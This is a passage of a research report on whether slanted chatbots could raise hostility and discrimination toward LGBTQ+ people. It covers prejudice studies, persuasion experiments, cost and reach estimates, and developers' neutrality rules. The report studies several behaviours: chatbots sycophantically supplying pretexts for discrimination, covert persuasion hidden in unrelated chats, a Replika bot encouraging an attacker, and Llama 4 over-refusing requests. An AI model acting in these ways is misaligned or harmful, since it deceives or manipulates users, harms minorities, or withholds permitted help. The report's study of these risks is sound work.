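Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) found a similar figure in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, a larger analysis of 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. The link between stated attitudes and behaviour was 0.11 after the researchers allowed for scores on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people associate a group with good or bad words. Of the 257 independent results, 182 concerned race or gender and the other 75 covered sexual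 orientation and several other subjects, so the figure for gay or transgender people could be quite different.

The link between prejudice and discrimination could well be different for LGBTQ+ people, because it varies between groups. In *Isms and schisms*, Jones, Sabat and colleagues (2017) found that racism was associated with discrimination at work, but sexism was not. Ageism was associated with discrimination in hiring but not in performance reviews.

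The link between attitudes and behaviour is weak for several reasons. Kurdi and colleagues note that attitudes should predict behaviour better when both concern the same thing, but a general feeling about a group is much broader than a particular act, such as refusing to rent someone a flat. The law, an employer or a partner may also stop people from acting on a prejudice. Teng and colleagues' results suggest that moral disapproval doesn't always make people want to punish. Poor measurement also hides part of the link. Most of the studies Kurdi and colleagues analysed were far too small, and the researchers who ran them regularly ignored measurement error.

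The link between prejudice and discrimination also depends on the type of prejudice. *Legitimating racial discrimination* (Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken, 2008) analysed 57 studies and found a moderate overall link between racial attitudes and discrimination. Emotional prejudice was twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs were. Beliefs were related only to discrimination that people reported themselves, while emotions were also related to discrimination that researchers observed.

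Chatbots have changed beliefs and policy opinions more easily than feelings, which are more closely related to discrimination. This is mildly reassuring if hostile persuasion works the same way, but nobody has tested that. A false belief can also matter a great deal when a decision depends on it. For example, a head teacher who wrongly thinks the law requires a rule may enforce it without disliking anyone.

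All these figures compare people who already have different attitudes, so they don't show what happens when one person's attitude changes. Someone who has opposed gay rights for decades may have friends, a congregation and habits that support that opposition, whereas someone who becomes slightly colder towards gay people after a chat still has the same friends and habits as before. The chat could therefore change their behaviour less than the correlations suggest.

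A weak link can still do a lot of harm across a society. Greenwald and colleagues point out that small effects matter when they reach many people or the same person repeatedly. Suppose prejudice adds a 2% chance of refusal each time a gay couple applies for a flat. After 20 independent applications, there is about a 33% chance that the couple has lost at least one flat to prejudice.

Prejudice may also predict social outcomes in a region better than it predicts one person's behaviour. The review *Systemic racism* reports this pattern for racial bias, using the average level of bias in each region. One explanation is that people's surroundings determine much of what they do. Another is that averaging removes a lot of measurement error. Regions also differ in many ways besides prejudice, so these comparisons can't show that changing a region's attitudes would change its outcomes.

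### How common the harm already is

Many LGBTQ+ people already experience discrimination and harassment. In 2023, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed more than 100,000 LGBTIQ people (the I stands for intersex) in 30 countries. More than a third said they had experienced discrimination in the previous year, a smaller share than in 2019. But just over half said they had been harassed, up from 37% in 2019, and 14% said they had been physically or sexually attacked in the previous five years, up from 11%.

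People chose to take part in this online survey, so the percentages may not describe all LGBTIQ Europeans, and the two groups of respondents may have differed from each other. ChatGPT was less than a year old in 2023, so something else must explain most of any increase. A further rise since then would not by itself be evidence that chatbots caused it.

More than a third of the respondents had thought about suicide in the previous year. Many researchers attribute the high rates of depression and suicidal thoughts among LGBTQ+ people partly to minority stress, the strain of experiencing, expecting and hiding from hostility. Surveys can't fully separate the effects of minority stress from other causes, but the health research on families and laws gives some idea of how harmful particular kinds of exclusion can be.

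### A parent who rejects a child

A parent can act on a changed opinion without anyone else's agreement. They may stop a child from seeing gay friends, refuse to use a transgender child's chosen name, or look for someone who promises to change the child's sexual orientation or gender identity. A chatbot's advice may also concern a specific decision, such as whether to send a child to a counsellor. General dislike of a group only weakly predicts behaviour, but a parent who asks that question is already considering a particular act.

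People seem to follow some of the personal advice they get from chatbots, as Luettgau and colleagues found, but the participants in that trial were deciding about their own lives. A parent deciding about a child may be more cautious, or may be frightened and want to act quickly.

The possible harm is severe. In a 2009 study by Caitlin Ryan and colleagues, 224 lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults described how their families had treated them during their teens. Those from highly rejecting families were 8.4 times as likely to report a suicide attempt as those from families that had shown little or no rejection. Ryan and colleagues later asked 245 LGBT young adults about efforts to change their sexual orientation. Among those who reported none, 22% had attempted suicide, compared with 48% of those whose parents had tried to change them at home and 63% of those whose parents had also sent them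 to a therapist or religious leader.

These studies relied on memory, and some parents may have sought help because their child was already in distress. But the associations are so strong that these limitations are unlikely to explain them completely. About a quarter of respondents to the European survey said they had experienced conversion practices in some form.

The main uncertainty is whether a chatbot would push a parent toward conversion therapy. In GLAAD's test, Llama 4 listed it among the options for someone asking about their own attraction, but the test did not involve a real parent or child. A parent who asks for help changing a child may also have already decided, in which case the chatbot might matter most by giving them a contact or talking them out of it.

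Chatbots can also support people whose families reject them. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people. Some LGBTQ+ participants felt that chatbots might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline, but some worried about sycophancy. The 60 LGBTQ+ participants were about 10 percentage points less likely than the 13 others to have used a chatbot in a given relationship situation, though the size of this difference is very uncertain because the comparison group was so small.

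### Employers, landlords and teachers

An employer with 100 applications can reject one for almost any reason, and the applicant will probably never learn why. A slight preference may decide between two similar candidates. Landlords have the same freedom when several people want a flat, and teachers make dozens of small decisions about whom to praise, discipline or protect from bullying.

Field experiments show that this kind of discrimination happens. András Tilcsik (2011) sent pairs of invented applications from men to 1,769 job advertisements in seven US states. One application in each pair mentioned a role in a gay student organisation. The other mentioned a role in a left-wing student group, so that employers who disliked political activism would have a reason to reject both. The gay applicants got positive responses to 7.2% of their applications, compared with 11.5% for the others.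 The gap varied considerably between states, which again suggests that local circumstances matter.

Tilcsik sent the applications before the US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that federal law forbids sacking people for being gay or transgender, so the gap may be smaller now. The experiment also measured employers' behaviour but not their opinions. Jones and colleagues studied the link between opinions and behaviour for other groups. They found that prejudice was more strongly associated with discrimination against real people than against hypothetical ones, so studies that ask managers to judge imaginary candidates may understate the link.

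A chatbot could contribute to discrimination without making anyone more prejudiced, by giving people another reason to refuse someone. *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks* (Saucier, Miller and Doucet) combined 48 tests of whether people helped Black and white people equally. On average there was almost no difference (d = 0.03). But people were more likely to discriminate when they could explain a refusal by something other than race, such as when helping would take longer or involve more risk.

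Chatbots are good at supplying reasons for a decision. A landlord who feels uneasy about renting to a gay couple might ask a chatbot to help him choose between two applications, and it could point to a gap in the couple's employment history that he would otherwise have ignored. The gap might be real, and he might sincerely believe he rejected them because of it. An agreeable chatbot would be especially likely to give him such a reason if it knew which applicants he preferred.

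This is a plausible mechanism, but no experiment in either Saucier's or Jones's analysis involved a chatbot. Many organisations also limit how much one person's opinion can affect a decision. A manager may have to score candidates on fixed criteria or persuade two colleagues, and applicants can sue. A private landlord with one flat faces far fewer of these constraints.

### Votes and restrictive laws

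Voting is the most direct way to act on a changed opinion. The ballot is secret, voting takes little effort, and a voter who opposes a right doesn't have to face anyone affected by the result. A vote can also concern the same policy as the changed opinion. The experiments in which chatbots changed views on restroom access or college fees are therefore more relevant to how people vote than to how they treat their neighbours.

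A fairly small shift in opinion can decide a close vote. In 2008, 52% of California voters supported Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. It would have failed if 3 in 100 voters had switched sides.

Laws of this kind seem to affect health. Julia Raifman and colleagues (2017) compared US states that legalised same-sex marriage with states that had not, using surveys of more than 700,000 school pupils. Legalisation was associated with a fall of 0.6 percentage points in the share of pupils who had attempted suicide in the past year, and a fall of 4 points among gay, lesbian and bisexual pupils. The researchers allowed for differences between states that stayed constant, but states that legalised early may have differed in other ways.

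It is much less clear that a conversation with a chatbot would still affect someone's vote on election day. The effect of the conversation usually fades within weeks, and during a campaign the voter will also hear from the other side, often in attack advertisements like the one that lowered support for the Miami law. Many opponents don't vote. Legislators and courts make most of the laws that affect LGBTQ+ people, so a chatbot that changed opinions would influence those laws only indirectly, through elections or what politicians believed their voters wanted.

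### Harassment and violence

Average attitudes are a poorer guide to violence than to votes for restrictive laws, because very few of the people who dislike a group will ever attack anyone. The risk of violence depends on whether hostile messages reach the few people who might, and whether those messages make an attack seem justified or urgent.

The best evidence that online messages can contribute comes from *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz. They studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and early 2017, ranging from property damage to assault and arson. They measured weekly hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that opposed immigration. They compared towns where many people used Facebook with similar towns where fewer did.

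In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in the towns with heavier Facebook use. This could be because heavy users live in places that react more strongly to the news, so Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook or local internet connections had failed. During these outages, the link between the posts and attacks largely disappeared, although people could still get the news from television and newspapers. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that there would have been about 13% fewer attacks without the posts.

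The outages make this much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of towns. The 13% is less certain, because it assumes that nothing else would have replaced the posts. The study also can't show which attackers had read them. Here, social media probably spread violence that already had other causes, such as a sudden rise in the number of refugees and a party campaigning against them.

Some of this could apply to a private chat. A chatbot can repeatedly present one-sided information about a minority to someone who is already angry. It can also respond to that person's own grievance, which a party's Facebook page can't do.

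But a private chat lacks much of what makes social media dangerous. On Facebook, thousands of people see the same post in the same week. They can see how many others like it, encourage one another and arrange to meet. Someone chatting privately with a chatbot can't see how other users react, and those users may be getting quite different answers. The German results are more relevant to a chatbot that posts publicly, as Grok does on X, because its hostile posts can reach the same audience as people's posts and attract similar approving replies.

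### When people think others agree

Those approving replies matter because many people keep a prejudice to themselves until they think others share it. Their sense of what others accept then changes, though their own attitude may not.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin showed this in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked people in eight strongly Republican states to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised some participants anonymity and led others to expect that someone might learn of their decision. Of those promised anonymity, 54% authorised the donation, compared with 34% of the others.

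The researchers told another group that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. People in this group were about as willing to donate publicly as privately. They had not become more willing to donate privately, so the information seems to have made them less ashamed of a view they already held rather than more hostile to immigrants. Trump's election victory also eliminated the gap between public and private donations among people who had not received the information.

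Norms can also change in favour of a minority. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 Americans five times, before and after the court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. The survey had no comparison group because the ruling reached everyone at the same time. In a separate experiment, people who read that a favourable ruling was likely also thought that others were more supportive, and became more supportive themselves.

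Unlike one person's conversation with a chatbot, an election or a court ruling is a good signal of what other people think, because everyone knows about it. Even if a chatbot made Maureen less comfortable with transgender children, she would have no reason to think that the other parents had changed their minds too. She might keep the view to herself, as many of Bursztyn and colleagues' participants did when others might have found out.

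A chatbot can still tell people what others think, accurately or not. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 500 Democrats and Republicans to estimate how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly shopping. Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' support for it. After ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party, participants gave estimates that were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the questions a second time.

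The chatbot was also biased. On the same five-point scale, it averaged 3.08 when playing a Republican, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. It improved Democrats' estimates because they had started even further from the truth. A chatbot that similarly exaggerated hostility towards gay couples could mislead someone who had judged their neighbours' views accurately. If that person was already prejudiced, the mistake could make them more willing to act on their prejudice.

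Users may also treat a chatbot's agreement as a sign that reasonable people agree with them. Telling a user that many families reject gay sons could have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by randomly varying what a chatbot tells people about local opinion, then asking them to act in public or in private, as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

### What people did after talking to a chatbot

Few chatbot experiments have measured what people do, and Crabtree and colleagues only asked people how likely they were to support transgender people in the future. Research on prejudice often has this weakness. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice and found that 76% tested light-touch interventions, whose long-term effects remain unclear.

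Lira Luttges and colleagues measured a real choice in their July 2026 study. People were somewhat more willing to meet a member of the other political party after talking to a chatbot that played one. Avoiding people is a mild form of exclusion, so the result is somewhat relevant to discrimination. The increase was clear among Republicans but could easily have been due to chance among Democrats, although the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

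People also avoid chatbots less than they avoid each other. In another of the team's experiments, participants found three minutes with someone from the other party as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chatbot playing such a person. Someone who would never discuss their views with a transgender colleague might discuss them with a chatbot. That conversation could prepare them to talk to the colleague, or it could replace talking to the colleague.

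The other experiment, *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (August 2026), is more relevant to hostility because one of its chatbots tried to divide people. The researchers analysed data from 658 white Americans, who each exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. One version argued that immigrants from Latin America share an American identity with other Americans, and another argued that they can be both American and Latin American. A third stressed cultural differences and possible conflicts. The control version discussed technology.

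Participants then rated how willing they were to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by signing a petition. They could also give their email address to up to three organisations that help immigrants.

| What the chatbot emphasised | Willingness to act (1–7) | Average number of sign-ups (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (control) | 3.45 | 0.27 |
| A shared American identity | 3.85 | 0.30 |
| Both identities | 3.54 | 0.31 |
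| Separate identities | 3.51 | 0.17 |

None of the differences in sign-ups was statistically significant. The chatbot that stressed separateness did not significantly change any of the other measures either, including how much participants saw immigrants as a separate group. This is some evidence that a divisive chatbot doesn't automatically make people less helpful.

It isn't strong evidence, because few people signed up for anything. The average in the divisive group was more than a third lower than in the control group, but the study was too small to tell whether this was chance (p = 0.22). GPT-4o may also have made a weak case for separateness, as it seems to have done when assigned the view that feminism had gone too far. Not signing up for a charity's emails is also different from treating an immigrant worse than other people.

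The one significant increase, in willingness to act after the chatbot stressed a shared identity, is also doubtful. The researchers excluded participants who could not correctly say what the chatbot had mainly discussed. They relaxed this rule for the shared-identity group, but it still removed about 35% of that group, compared with 2% of the control group. The people who remained in the shared-identity group may therefore have been more attentive or more sympathetic to immigrants than those in the control group.

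The experiment also shows that attitudes can be linked much more weakly to behaviour than to intentions. People who valued diversity more were considerably more likely to say they would act on immigrants' behalf (a correlation of 0.53). They were only slightly more likely to sign up for emails (0.13), even though signing up took less effort than most of the actions they had said they might take.

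### Linking a chatbot to a real act

QueerAF and GLAAD recorded what chatbots said about LGBTQ+ people, but neither linked an answer to later mistreatment by a parent, employer or attacker. Such a link would be hard to establish even where it existed, because chats are private, people rarely say why they rejected a tenant, and someone who quotes a chatbot to justify an act may have decided on it before the chat.

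A British criminal case shows how hard it can be to judge a chatbot's role, even with a full record of the conversation. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years.

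The messages show that the chatbot encouraged him, but not whether he would have acted without it. He was mentally ill and wanted revenge for a massacre that British troops committed in India in 1919. Investigators of an attack on a gay or transgender person would face the same problem. They would need to know what the attacker believed and planned before first messaging the chatbot, as well as what the chatbot wrote.

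## How large the effect could be

It is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in any one person's actions, but researchers can roughly estimate how many people's views a slanted chatbot might change. The estimate depends on how persuasive the slant is and how many people encounter it, and the number of people is much less certain.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues base their estimates on Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. An argument that persuades 1 in 100 listeners changes 10,000 minds if a million people hear it, which is more than the 100 minds changed by an argument that persuades 10 in 100 but reaches only 1,000 people.

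To find out how hard it is to expose people to a chatbot's message, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 in February 2025 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person typed anything, or fewer than 4 for every 1,000 accounts reached. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, users took the money without writing anything in 59% of the conversations.

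### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining one lasting supporter for a policy. Each conversation recruited through advertisements that offered no payment cost $3.68, including about five cents for running the model. They assumed that 5 conversations in 100 would produce a lasting supporter, because support for lower college fees was still about 5 points higher five weeks after their first experiment. At that rate, each lasting supporter would cost about $74. The estimate fell to $53 with advertisements that offered $1, and to $48 with recruitment through the survey platform Prolific.

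Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional advertising costs $100 per lasting supporter. They priced a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip at five cents a view, and asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used 1%, which reduces a 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one lasting supporter for every 2,000 views.

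They did not apply such a discount to the chatbot. The table shows the cost per persuaded voter if both lose the same share of their effect outside a survey.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison uses the best case for the chatbot and the worst case for the advertisement. A chatbot's effect may well shrink less than an advertisement's, since someone who chooses to have a conversation is paying attention. But with the median expert's figure, advertising would be far cheaper even if the chatbot's effect didn't shrink at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and also noticed that people who came through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those who came through Meta.

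A campaign would also have trouble reaching enough people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000 supporters. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. A group that wanted to use its own chatbot to turn voters against LGBTQ+ rights would face the same difficulty.

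### A chatbot that already has an audience

A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to pay for their attention. When Maureen asks the chatbot about her child's school, she starts the conversation herself, so giving her a slanted answer costs the company nothing extra. The limit that Chen and colleagues measured therefore applies much less to a slant in ChatGPT or Gemini than to a campaign looking for an audience.

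Most people rarely raise any particular subject, which limits a chatbot's chances to influence their views on it. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (regular payments to everyone, whether or not they work) for their eight-week experiment partly because conversations about jobs and money would give the chatbot many chances to bring it up. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised the subject with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added a news story and suggested topics to encourage economic conversations, but 40% of the group never saw the message.

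The covert persuasion raised support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. This was partly because the covert message rarely came up. But even after adjusting for people who never saw it, Velez and colleagues estimated that its effect was only about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words on the subject during a conversation about something else, while the open one wrote 212.

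A smaller test by the same team was closer to a slanted answer to a direct question than either version was. Participants were asked to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slant can have a noticeable effect when the user raises the subject, although the researchers paid these users to raise it.

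### A worked estimate

Suppose a popular chatbot gave slanted, hostile answers about transgender people's rights. The table lists the assumptions we would need to estimate the effect.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the chatbot | 100 million | A round number, about a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users |
| Share who discuss the subject with it | 1% | A guess |
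| Shift in opinion among them | 6 percentage points | Chen and colleagues' experiment on restroom access |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 40% | Follow-ups about a month after conversations on other political subjects |

100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.06 × 0.40 = 24,000

One million people would discuss the subject. Immediately afterwards, 60,000 more of them would hold the less accepting view than otherwise, and about a month later the difference would be 24,000. These are net figures, so more people could change their minds if some became more accepting.

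The 6 points come from a chatbot that was trying to persuade people to be more accepting, so using them here assumes that hostile arguments work equally well. The effect would probably be smaller if a chatbot wasn't trying to persuade people but its answers leaned one way.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumption changed | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
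|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 2,400 | 1 billion | 240,000 |
| Share who discuss the subject | 0.04% | 960 | 5% | 120,000 |
| Shift in opinion | 0.84 points | 3,360 | 20 points | 80,000 |
| Share that lasts | 15% | 9,000 | 60% | 36,000 |

The lower shift is 6 points multiplied by 14%, the median expert's discount for advertisements, and the higher one is close to the effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation. The 15% is roughly the share of the effect that remained five to ten months after the debating experiments, and the 60% is the share that remained three weeks after the conversations about social media. About 5 people would change their minds with all four lower values, and 6 million would with all four higher values. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is too wide for the calculation to serve as a forecast.

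The two assumptions about exposure vary far more than the two about persuasion. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Better figures on how often people ask chatbots about LGBTQ+ subjects would therefore improve the estimate more than another persuasion experiment would.

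The 0.04% is the share of conversations about abortion on Velez and colleagues' platform, not the share of users who discuss it. If every user had ten conversations a week and was equally likely to raise the subject, about 19% of users would raise it at least once in a year. In practice, a few interested people probably account for most of these conversations, so the true share of users should be between 0.04% and 19%. An estimate of 1% in a year is reasonable, but it is only a guess.

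People also ask chatbots more about elections when a vote is near. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during one week in September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day in November. People were also much more likely to ask for help weighing their options, or for a decision, in contests that get less attention, such as ballot measures. A vote on a local anti-discrimination law could bring many such questions within a few weeks, leaving little time for any effect to fade before polling day.

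The calculation also assumes that every answer on the subject is slanted the same way. If only a fifth were, the figure would fall from 24,000 to 4,800, and answers slanted towards acceptance would reduce it further.

Even 24,000 people would be 0.024% of the chatbot's users. No opinion poll could detect a change that small, and it would rarely decide a vote. But if some of those people are parents, the change could still matter a great deal to their children.

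### Why the estimate stops at opinions

If 1 in 1,000 of the 24,000 people went on to treat someone worse, that would be 24 people, and if 1 in 10 did, it would be 2,400. No existing study gives a good reason to prefer either figure, and attitudes generally predict behaviour only weakly.

In several experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people supported a cause and whether they then signed a real petition for it. In the larger experiment, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05. With only 15 combinations, the researchers could have missed a moderate link, but the result gives no basis for estimating how many acts would follow from a given shift in attitudes.

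Attitudes also changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If hostility works in a similar way, the people a chatbot pushes to act may be those who were already hostile. The 24,000 figure excludes them because their opinions didn't change. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so it is a poor guide to whether someone would evict a tenant or reject a child.

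### Reasons the estimate could be too high

The 6 points come from people who were paid to complete a conversation about restrooms. Someone at home can stop reading after one line or ask about something else. They will also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots, which may contradict what the first chatbot said. Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their views tend to be the hardest to change.

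*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if chatbots were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, we should have seen the results by now, since any campaign or intelligence agency can use one. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but weaker evidence against a small, unintended slant, because nobody would notice 24,000 changed opinions among 100 million people.

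### Reasons it could be too low

People use the same chatbot for months and may come to trust it, whereas most experiments involve one conversation with a chatbot the participants have never used before. So far there is little evidence that long use or trust makes the effect much larger. In an eight-week study, Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew from week to week, and people who saw the message more often were no more persuaded. The effect was larger among those who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. But eight weeks is short compared with how long many people have used ChatGPT.

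Chatbots are also getting better at persuasion, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared newer models with campaign advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

A more important reason may be that one model serves so many people. If 1,000 school counsellors each have their own prejudices, a parent who gets bad advice from one may get better advice from another, and across the country some of the errors cancel out. A chatbot with a consistent slant makes the same error in every school district. The small shifts in users' beliefs would then add up, even though no single conversation would be more persuasive.

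### What a short-term measure misses

The estimate measures persuasion as a change in the answer to a survey question. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, July 2026) argues that this is too narrow. The paper is about chatbots that try to correct false beliefs, and it draws on transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories.

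Wardle and colleagues think researchers have neglected how people understand chatbots. One person may think a chatbot consults all human knowledge, while another may think its makers programmed it with their politics. Some participants in the 2024 experiment dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one wrote, "I can’t argue with a computer." People also differ in how well they can judge where a chatbot's claims come from. An average effect of 6 points could therefore combine a large effect on people who defer to chatbots with no effect, or the opposite effect, on people who distrust them.

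Wardle and colleagues also worry that a failed attempt to persuade someone may strengthen the original belief, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how often this happens. The angry replies they quote show that some people resisted, but not that their beliefs hardened. If this does happen, a chatbot that lectured a hostile father about acceptance could make him more hostile.

Wardle and colleagues also object that a randomised experiment can't control the treatment, because the chatbot writes a different conversation for each person. In the 2024 experiment, one paragraph of instructions produced about 1.4 million words. That variation makes it hard to tell what in a conversation changed someone's mind. It doesn't invalidate the average effect, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random. Wardle and colleagues agree that such experiments remain essential.

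They want researchers to add interviews, close reading of transcripts and longer follow-ups, and to run studies in languages other than English and outside the wealthy countries where almost all of the existing ones took place. Interviews with parents whose child has just come out could show whether they checked the chatbot's answer, who else they asked, and what they said to the child afterwards.

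## Safeguards and the dispute over neutrality

Developers and governments can intervene at several steps between a slanted answer and the harm it could cause. The table shows which step each main safeguard targets and how well it has worked so far.

| Safeguard | Step it acts on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training and content rules | What the chatbot says | Sycophancy on relationship questions halved from one Claude model to the next |
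| Limits on operators' instructions | What the chatbot says | Weak, because most models argue whichever side the operator chooses |
| Instructions to be accurate | What the chatbot says | Cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds |
| Tests before release | What the chatbot says | Reveal some slants, but don't measure changes in opinion |
| Warnings to users | Whether the user's view moves | Made no difference in the writing experiment |
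| Correction afterwards | Whether the change lasts | Worked within minutes, when the second chatbot had a transcript |

Most safeguards act on the first step because developers control their models' answers but have very little control over what happens afterwards. Training can be effective at that step, and may explain why GPT-5.2 usually wouldn't promote conspiracy theories.

Developers have published little about whether a new model could make people more hostile to a minority. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. A company could test part of this risk without exposing volunteers to hostile arguments. It could ask a model to argue for a series of positions, from one side of an ordinary policy dispute to the claim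 that gay people are dangerous, then record which ones it argued for and how many false claims it made.

### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

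By default, the model should approach questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not take one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. If a father mentions that he is a conservative Muslim and asks about his gay son, the model should not assume that he wants a conservative answer. If he asks what his religion teaches, the model should tell him. Bard seems to have behaved differently in 2024, when it disagreed less with users simply because they had mentioned their faith.

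In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec against hateful content directed at protected groups and against targeted political manipulation. These rules probably still apply. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. He regrets that OpenAI deleted passages about kindness and loving humanity, which it had classed as style guidance. The new value of care includes some of the same ideas.

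Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the aim described in the Spec.

Anthropic's rules are similar. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms where possible, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would recognise. In training, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for matching written character traits, one of which is not producing rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to promote discrimination on grounds such as sexual orientation.

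A footnote exempts businesses that build their own products on Claude from the standards on even-handedness, as long as they obey the usage policy. In the persuasion experiments, for example, Claude argued for or against lower college fees for immigrants as instructed. The rules therefore limit what Claude volunteers more than what these businesses can make it argue.

There are good reasons to let operators choose a side. A church may want an app that explains its teaching on marriage, and an LGBTQ+ charity may want one that supports young people in coming out. Users of either app can see who runs it and why. But pupils would have no reason to suspect that a homework helper had secret instructions to disparage gay parents. Requiring operators to disclose such instructions would at least let people avoid the product, even though warnings don't seem to protect those who keep using it.

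### Testing for even-handedness

Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of requests that take opposing sides of a topic, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. It then uses a model to check whether the two answers are equally helpful. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The November 2025 version of the test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes.

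Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama scored lowest even though Meta had said it wanted the model to articulate both sides. Llama also refused 9% of the requests, more than any other model, although Meta had reported a refusal rate below 2% on its own prompts.

These scores are a rough guide at best. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. The main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models under test. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human raters agreed with one another on only 85%. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes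 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

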